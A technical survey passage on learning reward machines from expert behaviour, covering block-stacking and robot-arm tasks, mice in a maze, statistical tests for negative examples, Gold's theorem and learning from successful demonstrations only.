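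### Success and failure in one node

In the other task, the robot has to build X and then Y without passing through a bad arrangement, D. The true machine has four nodes.

| Node | X | Y | D | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: X is next | go to u₁, pay 0 | stay, pay 0 | go to u₃, pay 0.2 | stay, pay 0 |
| u₁: Y is next | stay, pay 0 | go to u₂, pay 0 | go to u₃, pay 0.2 | stay, pay 0 |
| u₂: success | stay, pay 1 | stay, pay 1 | stay, pay 1 | stay, pay 1 |
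| u₃: failure | stay, pay 0 | stay, pay 0 | stay, pay 0 | stay, pay 0 |

The bad arrangement gives a small reward immediately and none after that. Success gives no reward on arrival but a reward of 1 at every later step. A robot that enters D has therefore given up a large reward for a small one.

Once the robot reaches either final node, its actions no longer affect its reward, which is 1 per step after success and 0 per step after failure. Only the entropy term in its objective still depends on its choices, so the robot moves the blocks at random in both nodes.

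The robot has succeeded after the sequence X, I, Y, I and failed after X, I, D, I, but in any given arrangement it chooses each action with probability 1/9 after either sequence. The two sequences so do not form a negative example, and neither does any other pair in which one ends in success and the other in failure. With the exact policy to depth 8, Shehab and colleagues had 24,763 negative examples, and a machine with three nodes satisfied all of them. In that machine, Y at u₁ and D at either working stage lead to the same final node.

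Entering D is visible, because the robot stops working towards its goal and begins to move at random. An observer can therefore see that something has ended, but not which of the two endings the task has reached.

### Why one payment can replace an endless stream

Y and D lead to the same state in the merged machine, but the rewards on the arrows can still account for why the robot works towards Y and avoids D. The following calculation uses the rewards in the table above, but it does not come from Shehab and colleagues.

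With λ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the discount factor in the journal version, a reward of 1 per step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Random choice among nine actions adds log 9 ≈ 2.197 in entropy at each step, which is worth 219.7 in total. The success node is therefore worth 319.7 and the failure node 219.7.

In the true machine, the move that completes Y gives nothing immediately and leads to the success node, so it is worth

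0 + 0.99 × 319.7 = 316.5.

Now replace the two final nodes with a single one that never gives a reward, and put a payment of 99 on the arrow for Y. The same move is worth

99 + 0.99 × 219.7 = 316.5.

A move into D has value 0.2 + 0.99 × 219.7 = 217.7 in both machines. All other rewards are unchanged, so every action before the end has the same value in both machines and therefore the same probability. After the end, the robot moves at random in both. The two machines are therefore policy-equivalent, although one rewards success at every step and the other rewards it only once.

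The equivalent single reward is 99 rather than 100 because the arrow for Y gives 0 and the rewards of 1 start one step later. If arriving at Y also gave 1, the equivalent single reward would be 100.

This can be checked against the rewards that the preprint reports for the merged machine, which the method found with γ = 0.9. At that γ, the single payment should be 0.9 × 10 = 9. The reported rewards look very different from 9, 0.2 and 0, but potential shaping, which adds γφ(u′) − φ(u) to the reward on each arrow from u to u′, leaves the policy unchanged, as in the patrol. With φ equal to −64.4 at u₀, −57.85 at u₁ and −64.5 at the final node, shaping makes the simple payments almost the same as the reported rewards.

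| Event in the merged machine | Simple payment | After shaping | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| X at u₀ | 0 | 12.34 | 12.35 |
| D at u₀ | 0.2 | 6.55 | 6.57 |
| anything else at u₀ | 0 | 6.44 | 6.44 |
| Y at u₁ | 9 | 8.80 | 8.60 |
| D at u₁ | 0.2 | 0.00 | 0 |
| anything else at u₁ | 0 | 5.79 | 5.79 |
| anything at the final node | 0 | 6.45 | 6.45 |

Three of the seven rows fix the three values of φ, which leaves four to test the predictions. Three of those four match to within 0.02. The reward for Y differs from its prediction by 0.2, which is more than rounding can explain, but a reward of 1 on arrival at Y would make the prediction 9.80, which is much further off. The published figures therefore support the timing in the diagram.

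Such a table is also misleading. Building X seems to matter more than finishing the task, and the robot seems to receive a large reward for doing nothing.

A single reward is equivalent to an endless stream of rewards only at the discount factor used to compute it. If someone took the reward of 99 from the merged machine and trained a robot with γ = 0.9, success would be worth eleven times as much as it is under the true machine at that discount factor, and the robot would pursue it more single-mindedly than the designer's reward justifies.

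### Over a thousand machines with four nodes

The search stops at the smallest diagram that fits, so it never reaches four nodes in this task. Shehab and colleagues also ran the solver with four nodes, the true number, and found more than 1,000 solutions. They attribute this to ambiguity in the specification, since a sequence that ends in success and one that ends in failure can look identical in the expert's policy.

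Longer label sequences would not remove this ambiguity. They help only by supplying new negative examples, but success and failure produce the same behaviour however long the sequence is. The paper's theorem shows that, for 60 states and four nodes, negative examples from sequences longer than 60 × 4² = 960 labels never exclude a diagram that the shorter ones allow. Even with sequences of that length, the theorem guarantees only a policy-equivalent machine, and the merged machine already is one.

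One can also calculate how many solutions must remain however long the sequences are. This count, which is again not from the paper, assumes the four labels in the true machine's table and the non-stuttering condition from the patrol. A four-node diagram that fits the complete policy must do everything the merged machine does, and it has one more node than that requires.

| Use of the spare node | Solutions |
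|---|---|
| The task never enters it | 432 |
| It splits the final node in two | 552 |
| It splits the stage before X in two | 30 |
| It splits the stage between X and Y in two | 12 |
| Total | 1,026 |

The first row shows how the numbers get so large. If the task never enters the spare node, the behaviour does not constrain the arrows that leave it, but full specification still requires the solver to draw them. Non-stuttering permits three destinations for X, three for Y, two for D and four for I, which makes 72 combinations. The spare node, the final node and the node for "Y is next" can also swap numbers in six ways, giving a total of 72 × 6 = 432.

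The true machine appears six times among the 552 diagrams that split the final node, once for each numbering. The others divide the endings differently. In one, visiting D after X leads to the same final node as success, while visiting D before X leads to the other. In another, Y and D lead to the same final node, and rebuilding X afterwards moves the task to the other one. All of these diagrams predict the robot's behaviour perfectly.

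Longer sequences would remove any machines on the solver's depth 8 list that were not policy-equivalent to the true one, but they could never reduce the list below 1,026 machines.

The observer would need different evidence to separate the endings. Seeing the rewards would be enough, since success gives a stream of ones and failure a stream of zeros. A small change to the task would also work. If success gave 1 only while the blocks stayed in arrangement Y, the robot would tend to leave them there after succeeding but would still move them at random after failing, so the two endings would produce negative examples.

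### A million demonstrations and one missing event

With simulated demonstrations and three nodes, the learner can at best narrow the solutions to two, which are the same merged machine with its nodes numbered differently. It quickly got close to this result and then stopped improving.

| Demonstrations | Negative examples | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 | 40 |
| 200 | 37 | 8 |
| 500 | 77 | 8 |
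| 1,000 | 130 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 1,680 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,771 | 4 |

The four solutions give only two distinct diagrams. One is the merged machine, which Shehab and colleagues treat as the correct answer in this comparison. In the other, D at u₁ leaves the task in u₁, so the bad arrangement has no effect once the robot has built X but still ends the task if it comes before X.

Unlike the merger, this ambiguity could be resolved by behaviour. Shehab and colleagues give a pair of sequences that would resolve it. In one, the robot leaves X, returns, and then works towards Y. In the other, it passes through D before returning to X, and then moves at random. They explain that simulating such a pair might take a much larger dataset, because a robot that moves at random after D seldom returns to X.

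The robot's return to X is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since the learner could compare behaviour in an intermediate arrangement soon after D. The payments point to an earlier one, which is that this expert almost never enters D after X in the first place. With λ = 1, the probability of an action is e raised to the difference between the value of that action and the value of the robot's current situation. Entering D is worth 217.7, as calculated above. Suppose the robot is next to D and still ten moves from Y. Going straight to Y is worth

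99 × 0.99⁹ + 219.7 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 289.2,

so its situation is worth at least that much. The probability of entering D is then at most about e⁻⁷¹, which is less than one in 10³⁰. If the demonstrations came from an expert with these payments and this discount factor, a million of them would contain no such event, and neither would a billion.

Runs that begin in D would be an exception, because they would show what D does at u₀. This fits the result, since both remaining diagrams have the correct arrow for D at u₀ and differ only in what D does at u₁.

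The discount factor makes a great difference here. With γ = 0.9, success is worth only 9 on arrival, and by the same comparison a robot three moves from Y could enter D with a probability of up to about 4 per cent. A soft expert gives every action some probability, so unlimited data would eventually reveal the arrow. But the demonstrations show what D does less often as the designer cares more about avoiding it. When the stakes are high, the probability of entering D can be so small that a soft expert is in practice as uninformative about its mistakes as a strict one.

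### Reading the two diagrams

The designer intended D to ruin the task, but neither of the diagrams that remain after a million demonstrations shows this. In the merged machine, D leads to the same state as success, so a reader who looks only at the arrows would take it for another way to finish. In the rival machine, D is irrelevant after X, so a reader would conclude that the robot may pass through it freely.

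The rewards partly correct the merged diagram. In their simple form, they are 99 for Y and 0.2 for D, so a careful reader could see that D is a poor way to end. But a user who kept the diagram and replaced the rewards might reasonably give a reward of 1 for reaching the final node. A robot trained on that reward would go to D whenever D was closer than Y, which is the opposite of what the designer wanted. Converting the diagram into a task automaton would have a similar effect, because it would mark the shared final node as "task completed".

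Using the rival can lead to mistakes even with its own rewards. If the shortest way from X to Y leads through D, a robot using the rival has no reason to go around. Under the true machine, that route would earn 0.2 and lose a reward of 99. A monitor based on the rival would also approve the run X, D, Y, because the rival stays in u₁ after D and moves to the final node on Y.

### When the smallest machine is the right choice

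Shehab and colleagues look for a minimal machine, meaning one with the fewest nodes of all the machines that are policy-equivalent to the true one. In the avoidance task, this preference reduces the number of solutions from at least 1,026 to two without changing the predicted behaviour. It also rules out many meaningless solutions, including every machine with a node that the task never enters. In the patrol task and the plain stacking task, the smallest machine that fits the exact policy is the true one.

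The preference for a minimal machine has a different effect when the learner can see the rewards. Corazza (2025) notes that methods that learn from visible rewards also infer a minimal machine, because it helps an agent learn the best behaviour quickly and makes an unclear reward structure easier to interpret. But that machine must reproduce every reward in the data. If it merged the success and failure nodes, it would give the wrong reward after one of them, so the learner would have to keep them separate. When the rewards are hidden, the machine only has to reproduce behaviour, so it loses any distinction that the expert no longer acts on.

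The smallest machine that fits an expert's behaviour is most likely to lose the distinction between good and bad endings. It tends to keep working stages separate because they usually differ in what the robot has to do next. After a final stage, the robot may have nothing left to do whether the task went well or badly, so the machine can merge the two endings. An observer who knows that failure is possible can require separate nodes for success and failure before the search starts. The designer has to supply that knowledge because the demonstrations do not contain it.

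## A robot arm and mice in a maze, where the policy must be estimated

In the patrol, the learner knew the expert's exact action probabilities, so it could treat any difference in behaviour as a negative example. An observer with recordings can only count actions, and two sets of counts almost always differ. Shehab and colleagues therefore needed a way to decide which differences in the counts reflect real differences in behaviour, and a solver that can tolerate a few wrong decisions. They used both on a simulated robot arm, whose true task they knew, and on recordings of mice in a maze, for which the true task is unknown.

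### From counts to negative examples

The estimate of the prefix tree policy is a simple proportion:

π̂(a|s,σ) = (times the expert chose a in s after σ) / (times the expert was in s after σ).

Suppose an animal turns left half the time at a junction, whatever it did before. An observer might see two left turns and one right after one label sequence, and one left and two right after another. The estimated probabilities of turning left would be 0.67 and 0.33, although the true probability is one half in both cases. If the learner treated every such difference as a negative example, it would conclude that almost no two histories lead to the same node.

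Shehab and colleagues accept a difference only if it is too large to be a likely accident. Let d be the sum, over all actions, of the absolute differences between the two estimates. It runs from 0 for identical behaviour to 2 for behaviour with nothing in common. For a sequence that the expert followed into state s on n occasions, a bound by Weissman and colleagues (2003) limits the probability that the estimate is off by d/2 or more to

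δ = (2^|A| − 2) · exp(−n d²/8),

where |A| is the number of actions. If the true behaviour were the same after both sequences, at least one estimate would have to be off by that much. The learner therefore accepts the pair as a negative example if δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ α in at least one state, where α is a threshold that the user picks.

The formula shows how much data the test requires. These are the visits needed on each side when both sequences have the same number:

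| Setting | d = 2 | d = 1 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 actions, α = 0.001 (the mice) | 21 | 82 | 328 |
| 25 actions, α = 0.001 (the arm) | 50 | 200 | 798 |
| 25 actions, α = 0.00001 (the arm) | 60 | 237 | 946 |

Halving the difference in behaviour quadruples the number of visits needed, while making the threshold a hundred times stricter increases it by less than a fifth. Some false pairs can still be accepted, because α limits the risk of error only for a single comparison. The learner compares many pairs, testing each in every state where both sequences occur, and accepts a pair if it passes in any one of those states.

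If the test misses a real difference, the learner has one fewer constraint and may be left with extra candidates, but the true machine is still among them. If the test reports a difference that doesn't exist, the resulting false negative example rules out the true machine, because the true machine sends both sequences to the same node and the constraint forbids this.

### Constraints that the solver may break

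A stricter threshold can make false pairs rarer but cannot exclude them, so Shehab and colleagues replace ordinary satisfiability with a weighted variant called MAX-SAT. Determinism, full specification and non-stuttering remain hard constraints, which every solution must meet. The negative examples become soft constraints, and the solver looks for the diagrams that satisfy as many of them as possible.

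This works if false pairs are few and do not all support the same wrong machine. The true machine violates only the false pairs. Another machine could beat it only by satisfying more false pairs than the number of true pairs it violates, which is hard when there are far more true pairs. A systematic error, such as a label that is always wrong in one place, would be more dangerous, because it could produce many false pairs that a single wrong machine satisfies.

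*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* handles noisy labels in a similar way, with a learner that attaches a penalty to each example instead of treating all examples as certain. The paper also warns that an agent may collect only successful runs along one path, and so miss the failures and alternative routes that would reveal other parts of the machine. Soft constraints help when examples are wrong, but they can't make up for these missing ones.

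They also remove the original search's stopping point. A diagram of any size is now acceptable, even a single node that violates every negative example, and adding nodes never lowers the best score. Someone therefore has to choose the number of nodes, which matters little for the arm but a good deal for the mice.

### The arm and its three targets

The simulated arm has two joints and moves in a plane. Three coloured targets lie in different quadrants, and the arm must reach blue, then yellow, then red. Shehab and colleagues trained the expert by reinforcement learning to bring the tip of the arm close to whichever target was active. When recording its behaviour, they switched to the next target as soon as the arm reached the current one. They never gave the expert a reward machine, but its actions depend on the arm's state and the active target, as they would if it followed one.

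They recorded a million runs of 160 steps each. Counting requires discrete states, so they divided the joint angles into steps of 10 degrees and the joint speeds into steps of 0.25 radians per second, which gives about 17.4 million states. They made the expert choose each action as if the arm were at the centre of its current cell. Otherwise the expert might act differently at different points in the same cell, and the learner could mistake this for a change of stage.

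Even a million runs contain only 160 million steps, or about nine per state, before the learner divides them by label sequence. The test needs at least 50 visits on each side, so most states contribute nothing and the evidence comes from the few that the arm visits often.

| α | Negative examples | False-positive rate | False pairs | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,472 | 1.90% | 28 | 4 |
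| 0.0001 | 1,193 | 1.67% | 20 | 4 |
| 0.00001 | 882 | 1.36% | 12 | 4 |

The false-positive rate here is the share of accepted pairs that are false, which Shehab and colleagues could calculate because they knew the true machine. Multiplying this rate by the number of accepted pairs gives the number of false pairs. Going from the loosest threshold to the strictest removes 16 false pairs but also 574 true ones. A threshold a hundred times stricter might be expected to remove more of the false pairs, so small counts may not be their only cause.

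The solver found no machine when it had to satisfy all the negative examples. The weighted variant found four solutions at every threshold. These were two different diagrams, each with its nodes numbered in two ways. Having two numberings implies that each diagram has three nodes, one for each target.

Shehab and colleagues then used the true machine to delete the false pairs, and the learner returned the same two diagrams, so the false pairs had not changed the weighted variant's result. If the true machine also has three nodes, one of the two diagrams is the intended task, because the true machine satisfies every true negative example. The other diagram fits the recordings equally well.

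The rival can hardly differ in the main order, because the runs contain many cases of the arm heading for yellow after blue and for red after yellow. The disagreement must concern a target that the arm touches out of turn. For instance, the arm might brush against blue again on its way from yellow to red. In the intended task this changes nothing, but in a rival it could send the task back a stage, so that yellow is next again. Non-stuttering permits only these two outcomes for blue at that stage, so a lack of evidence about this event would leave exactly two diagrams. The stacking task had the same gap, where the last rival differed in what happens when the robot rebuilds X. Too little evidence about touching yellow before blue would also leave two diagrams, one of which lets the arm skip blue.

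For the arm, Shehab and colleagues report the diagrams without rewards. The expert's training reward was the negative distance to the active target, which changes with every movement, so a table with one number for each node and label could not express it.

### Two nodes for a thirsty mouse

The maze data come from Rosenberg and colleagues (2021). Their maze is a binary tree with 127 positions, 64 of them dead ends. According to *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026), the only possible move from a dead end is back. One dead end has a water port. Two groups of ten mice, one with restricted access to water and one with unrestricted access, moved freely through the maze in the dark for seven hours.

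Shehab and colleagues used 200 trajectories, each 22 steps long, that Ashwood, Jha and Pillow had selected from the water-restricted group for a 2022 study. At each step a mouse can stay, go left, go right or reverse. The water port is labelled W, the home position H, and each of the other 125 positions I.

The whole dataset has 4,400 steps, an average of about 35 per position before they are divided by history. The test requires at least 21 visits in each group being compared, even when the mouse's choices in one group have nothing in common with those in the other. It can therefore succeed only in heavily used positions, presumably those on the route between home and the water.

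With α = 0.001 and at most two nodes, the learner found a single machine. Shehab and colleagues say it is consistent with mice that first try to reach the water port and drink, and then switch to exploring the maze or going home. On this reading, visiting the port moves the mouse from the first node to the second.

The uniqueness result is weaker than it may seem, because the learner found the best of only 27 machines. With two nodes and non-stuttering, each label can leave the node as it is, always lead to the first node, or always lead to the second, so three labels allow 3³ = 27 machines. With three nodes there are 10³ = 1,000 machines, and the learner no longer returned just one.

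The labels restrict the answer even more than the node limit does. A reward machine can change its stage only in response to a label, and 125 of the 127 positions have the same label. If a mouse gives up after a long search, or starts for home because it is tired, no label marks the change. Exploring and going home therefore share a node, and the machine cannot distinguish them. Without the label W, the learner could not have placed a change of stage at the water port, even if the mice clearly behaved differently after drinking. The method also starts every run in the first node, so it treats each of the 200 trajectories as beginning with the same motive.

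### How well the learned reward fits the mice

Finding the rewards requires the logarithm of every action probability, but about 92 per cent of the estimated probabilities were zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Shehab and colleagues therefore raised every value below 0.05 to 0.05.

The policy table has 1,016 entries, for two nodes, 127 positions and four actions, and about 81 of them were not zero. Each combination of position and node that the mice visited has at least one nonzero entry, so they visited at most about 81 of the 254 combinations. The rest were filled in with the same value for all four actions, as if the mouse chose at random there. Some zeros reflect walls rather than preferences, because a mouse at a dead end cannot turn left or right. Such entries make up a quarter of the table.

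Where the mice's actions were recorded, the minimum probability of 0.05 directly affects the result. Its logarithm is about −3, so with λ = 1 an action the mice never took comes out about three units worse than one they always took. A minimum of 0.01 would have made the difference 4.6 units, and the recordings give no reason to prefer either minimum.

The policy derived from the learned reward is at a distance of 2.66 from the observed policy, only about a tenth closer than a policy that picks actions at random, which is at 2.97. One reason is that the reward consists of six numbers, one for each node and label, that must account for choices in the entire maze. Shehab and colleagues also note that real animals do not fit the maximum-entropy assumption perfectly.

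One of the three-node machines did slightly worse, at 2.71. A three-node machine can reproduce the two-node machine exactly by leaving its third node unused, so the best three-node machine must fit at least as well. However, the learner selects diagrams by the number of negative examples they satisfy rather than by this distance, and 2.71 is the result for only one of the diagrams it found. It is therefore not evidence that the mice have only two stages.

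The poor fit casts doubt mainly on the rewards, because the diagram can be found even if the mice don't maximize anything. The claim that mice behave differently after visiting the port is therefore better supported than any reward value attached to it.

### Other inferences from the same mice

Several groups have inferred rewards from this maze without using reward machines. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow modelled the reward as a weighted blend of maps that each give every position a value, with the weights changing smoothly over time. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, instead assumed that a mouse switches between intentions, each with its own reward. In the water-restricted mice, they describe a "thirsty" intention that leads straight to the port and a "tired" one that leads back to the entrance and keeps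 the mouse there.

The newest of these studies, *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* by Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), uses 238 trajectories of 500 steps, also from the water-restricted mice. A small recurrent neural network takes the mouse's positions and actions so far and estimates which intention is active, so a switch does not need a labelled event. With three intentions, Sheng and colleagues found one that leads to the water, one that leads home and one that spreads over the outer parts of the maze without a clear target. They report that Ashwood's group and a 2025 study by Ke and colleagues had identified the same three.

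All these studies distinguish seeking water from what the mouse does afterwards. They differ on whether exploring and going home are separate purposes, which is harder to tell from the data than the tidy names suggest. Sheng and colleagues measured how well their model predicts moves in trajectories it was not fitted to. The last column converts their log-likelihoods into the typical probability the model gave to the mouse's actual move.

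| Intentions | Log-likelihood | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.871 | 0.42 |
| 2 | −0.760 | 0.47 |
| 3 | −0.646 | 0.52 |
| 4 | −0.587 | 0.56 |
| 5 | −0.546 | 0.58 |
| 6 | −0.521 | 0.59 |

Adding a third intention improves prediction as much as adding the second did, which is a reason to doubt that two stages are enough. A fourth adds about half as much, and prediction keeps improving as more are added. Sheng and colleagues chose three because the task has two obvious events, water and home, later gains were smaller, and three allowed a direct comparison with Ke and colleagues. In the maze, but not in their other experiments, they also penalized rapid switching, which makes the inferred phases longer and easier to name. The studies agree, but their agreement rests on the same animals and on choices that each group made knowing the earlier results.

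No one can check these answers for the mice against a true machine, as Shehab and colleagues did for the arm. The usual substitute is to test how well a model predicts unseen moves. This is a better test than fit to the training data, but it doesn't measure whether the reward is right. In a simulated grid where Sheng and colleagues knew the two true policies, their model predicted the expert best, but a simpler method with a single reward came closer to the true values for one of the policies, with an average error of 2.06 against 2.40. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) also starts with simulated tasks whose rewards are known before turning to mice. Such tests show whether a method can recover the kind of reward built into the simulation, but a mouse may have other kinds of motives.

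The water port, for example, delivers water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that has just drunk has a reason to leave even if it is still thirsty. The two-node machine describes the change at the port equally well whether the mouse has had enough or has learned that the port is dry for a while. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by shortening the delay, since a thirsty mouse would then tend to stay and drink again, while a satisfied one would still leave.

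## Learning from successful runs only, with blocks on video and paths around lava

The tests on the robot arm and the mice needed dozens of visits to the same state to separate two stages of a task. People who teach robots by demonstration usually provide far fewer runs, sometimes only one, and the runs are almost always successful. A few runs are not enough to estimate action probabilities, so many methods look only at the order of events. They often produce a task automaton, which accepts a run that ends in a completed node.

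An automaton with a single node, marked as completed, accepts every possible run, so it fits any set of successful runs perfectly but contains no information about the task. A failed run would rule it out, but failures can be hard to collect. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* that observing failures in medicine or driving could mean injuring patients or hitting pedestrians.

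### Gold's theorem and the usual remedies

More successful runs do not always help. E. Mark Gold proved this in 1967, and *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives a short version of the proof. In his setup, the learner receives an endless sequence of successful runs, one at a time, that includes every run the task allows. After each run, the learner guesses the task. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes.

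Suppose the possible tasks are to post exactly one letter, one or two letters, up to three, and so on, plus the task of posting any number. We show the learner one-letter runs until it guesses the first task, then add two-letter runs until it guesses the second, and so on. If the learner keeps moving to the next guess, the runs together are a complete presentation of "any number", but the learner never settles on that task. If it jumps to "any number" while we are showing runs of up to n letters, we keep showing only those runs. If it then drops that guess, we continue as before. If it never does, it is wrong about the task of posting up to n letters. No learner can therefore learn every task in the collection.

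Johnson stresses that the theorem is about collections of tasks and doesn't depend on how complicated any one task is. It also applies to every learner, whatever its memory or biases. The difficulty arises when one task's successful runs include all of another's.

Limiting the number of nodes avoids Gold's argument, because it leaves only finitely many automata. Roy and colleagues set such a limit and also require the automaton to be a tightest fit, as Avellaneda and Petrenko proposed in 2018. This means that no other automaton within the limit accepts all the demonstrations but fewer runs overall. Their algorithm starts with the automaton that accepts everything and repeatedly uses a constraint solver to find a stricter one, until none exists. Bordais and Neider (2025), in *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting*, instead minimize the number of accepted sequences of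 up to 2n − 2 events, where n is the limit on nodes. They prove that deciding how low this number can go is NP-complete. In experiments, their algorithm performed worse than Roy and colleagues', but a related heuristic looked promising for giving the older algorithm a better starting point.

The limit on nodes largely determines what the learner concludes. For example, the learner might see only the run S, P from the errand, in which the agent buys a stamp and posts the letter. With a limit of one node, the only automaton that fits accepts every run. With a limit of four, the tightest fit accepts only S, P, because three nodes can follow the run and any departure from it can lead to the fourth. This automaton would reject a run in which the agent crossed the bench on its way to the postbox.

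Three nodes are the right number for the errand, but even then its true automaton is not a tightest fit. The true automaton still accepts after the agent leaves the postbox. An automaton that returns to the start at that point accepts strictly fewer runs and also fits the demonstration. More data would correct this only if it included runs that continue after the agent leaves the postbox. With a limit on nodes, a learner that always picks a tightest fit eventually finds the true task if every successful run appears in the data, but an expert shows only the runs it has some reason to make.

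Other remedies use knowledge from outside the demonstrations. Some methods consider only formulas that match a template. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026), a person supplies a safety rule, and every run that breaks it counts as a failed demonstration. This gives the learner a potentially infinite supply of failures without anyone having to cause one. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* adds runs generated from an earlier reward machine, if one exists.

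### From video frames to a reward machine

Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, infer a reward machine from videos of a simulated robot arm arranging blocks. The videos come without labels or rewards. The method has four steps:

1. A pre-trained image network turns each video frame into a list of numbers, so that similar frames have similar lists.
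2. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN groups frames that lie close together. It ignores frames in sparse regions, where too few others are nearby.
3. The frame nearest the centre of each group becomes the picture of a sub-goal. Each picture supplies one node and one label, and the label holds whenever the current frame is close enough to the picture.
4. Every transition starts as undefined. The learner replays the demonstrations and enters a transition only when it sees one label follow another.

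Baert and colleagues assign the rewards rather than having the learner infer them. They give a reward of 1 for reaching the final node and add potential-based shaping, where a node d arrows from the end has potential γᵈ. The total reward is then 0 for moving one arrow closer, 1 for finishing, and slightly negative for staying put. For example, if γ is 0.9, staying put two arrows from the end gives −0.081.

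Because each label always leads to its own node, the machine's current node shows only which picture it recognized last. This is enough for simple block tasks, where the picture shows everything done so far. It would fail for the patrol with a hallway, because all the hallway frames would share one node with arrows to A, B, C and D, so the robot could go from A through the hallway straight to D. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2024) describes a related method by the same group that keeps more of the history, with each node standing for the set of sub-goals completed so far. That method records each sub-goal only once per run, so it couldn't represent a patrol that starts again.

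### What the frequency filter keeps

The clustering assumes that sub-goals appear more often in expert demonstrations than other states. While the arm carries a block across the table, each position takes up only a few frames. These are too sparse to form a cluster, so the machine omits the movement. The finished placement stays in view for longer and becomes a node. The clustering therefore removes a lot of irrelevant behaviour without anyone having to label it.

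DBSCAN could also remove a brief but necessary step. Suppose the robot had to tap a button before stacking two blocks, and the tap took five frames. In the two-block stacking task, DBSCAN needed at least 15 nearby frames to start a group, so the tap would get no node. The learned machine would then give the full reward to a robot that skipped the button.

The opposite error, treating an irrelevant habit as part of the task, is also possible. If the expert always rested its arm in the same spot before stacking, the image of the resting arm could become a node. The only arrow into "stacked" would then come from "resting", so a robot that stacked the blocks without pausing would not get the reward.

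Baert and colleagues tuned the frame threshold, the clustering distance and the matching distance separately for each task. Tuning these settings requires some way to recognize a good set of sub-goals, so their knowledge of the tasks may have helped produce the correct machines.

### Three blocks in any order

The learner inferred the correct machine in all five tasks. In the Stack tasks, the blocks go on top of one another in a fixed order; in the Place tasks, each block goes to its own spot on the table; and in the Pyramid task, two blocks form the base for a third.

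| Task | Valid orders | Demonstrations | Frames needed to start a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-2 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Place-2 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Stack-3 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| Pyramid-3 | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| Place-3 | 6 | 6 | 110 |

The number of demonstrations equals the number of valid orders every time. For Place-3, six is the minimum. The machine needs eight nodes, one for each set of blocks already in place. Three arrows leave the empty table, six lead from one placed block to two, and three lead to the finished arrangement. Two orders share each of the first three and last three arrows, but each of the middle six belongs to only one order, so the demonstrations must include all six orders.

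| Arrow in the middle | The only order that uses it |
|---|---|
| from {1} to {1, 2} | 1, 2, 3 |
| from {1} to {1, 3} | 1, 3, 2 |
| from {2} to {1, 2} | 2, 1, 3 |
| from {2} to {2, 3} | 2, 3, 1 |
| from {3} to {1, 3} | 3, 1, 2 |
| from {3} to {2, 3} | 3, 2, 1 |

Leaving out one demonstration therefore removes exactly one valid transition, as long as the nodes stay the same. This agrees with Baert and colleagues' description of the published machine, in which each possible order is a different route through the nodes.

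Suppose the order 1, 2, 3 is missing and a robot follows it. After the robot places the second block, the machine is at {1} and has no entry for the picture of blocks 1 and 2. If an undefined entry means "stay", the machine remains at {1}. It also has no arrow from {1} to the finished arrangement, so the robot gets no reward when it places the third block and completes the task. Baert and colleagues observed similar stalls because the image matching sometimes missed a correct placement, which could leave the robot stuck at one node until the episode ended.

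The missing demonstration could matter more because of the frequency filter. Each intermediate picture appears in two of the six demonstrations, so losing this one halves the number of frames that show {1} and {1, 2}. With the threshold still at 110, the filter might remove both nodes.

If only the arrow is missing, a robot that uses the machine to plan loses very little, because five routes remain and the robots in the experiment settled on a single route anyway. The missing arrow matters if block 3 is unavailable after block 1 is in place, since the robot should then continue with block 2. It also matters when the machine scores someone else's work, as with the last rival in the stacking task. The gap is visible, unlike an entry that a solver has filled in, so the learner could ask a person about it.

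The demonstrations came from a program that Baert and colleagues wrote to cover all the variations. An expert who chose among the six orders at random would need about 15 demonstrations on average to show them all, and the chance that six random demonstrations cover all six orders is 1.5 per cent. An expert with a favourite order would take longer. The experiment therefore shows that the method can record the variety in its data, but someone had to know the valid orders in advance to supply that variety. Larger tasks don't require a demonstration of every order. Four blocks have 24 orders, but 12 well-chosen demonstrations contain every arrow, because the machine can combine the start of one order with the end of another.

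An earlier method, from *Disentangled Planning and Control in Vision Based Robotics via Reward Machines* (2020), treats the gaps differently. Camacho, Varley and colleagues also draw an arrow only between stages that follow each other in some demonstration, using features that a person defines, but they use the arrows only to measure the distance to the goal for reward shaping. The machine moves to whatever stage the features indicate and gives a reward of 1 for any run that reaches the goal. The missing order 1, 2, 3 would therefore earn the reward, and so would a forbidden order if the final arrangement looked the same. Because of this, Camacho and colleagues restrict the construction to tasks whose goal does not depend on history.

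### Comparison with the true machine

Baert and colleagues also trained robots with the true machine, which read the exact block positions from the simulator. They averaged the results over ten training runs. The true and inferred machines produced similar learning curves in most tasks, but in Stack-3 the true machine led to a higher reward. In Place-3 the robots with the inferred machine placed the blocks more accurately, because two of the ten runs with the true machine failed to learn the task.

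These results are stronger evidence for the sub-goals than for the transitions. Placement error measures how far the blocks are from their goal positions, so a robot can score well by following one valid route. A machine that lacked the other five routes of Place-3 could have produced the same score.

### LATMOS and artificial failures

Another way to learn from successes is to make up failures. In *LATMOS*, Zhan, Dong and colleagues (2025) cut each successful run at every step and continue it with random observations, labelling the real part correct and the random part incorrect. An encoder turns each observation into features, a sequence model keeps a summary of the task so far, and a decoder estimates the probability that the run is still correct. The summary replaces the nodes, so there is no diagram to check for missing arrows.

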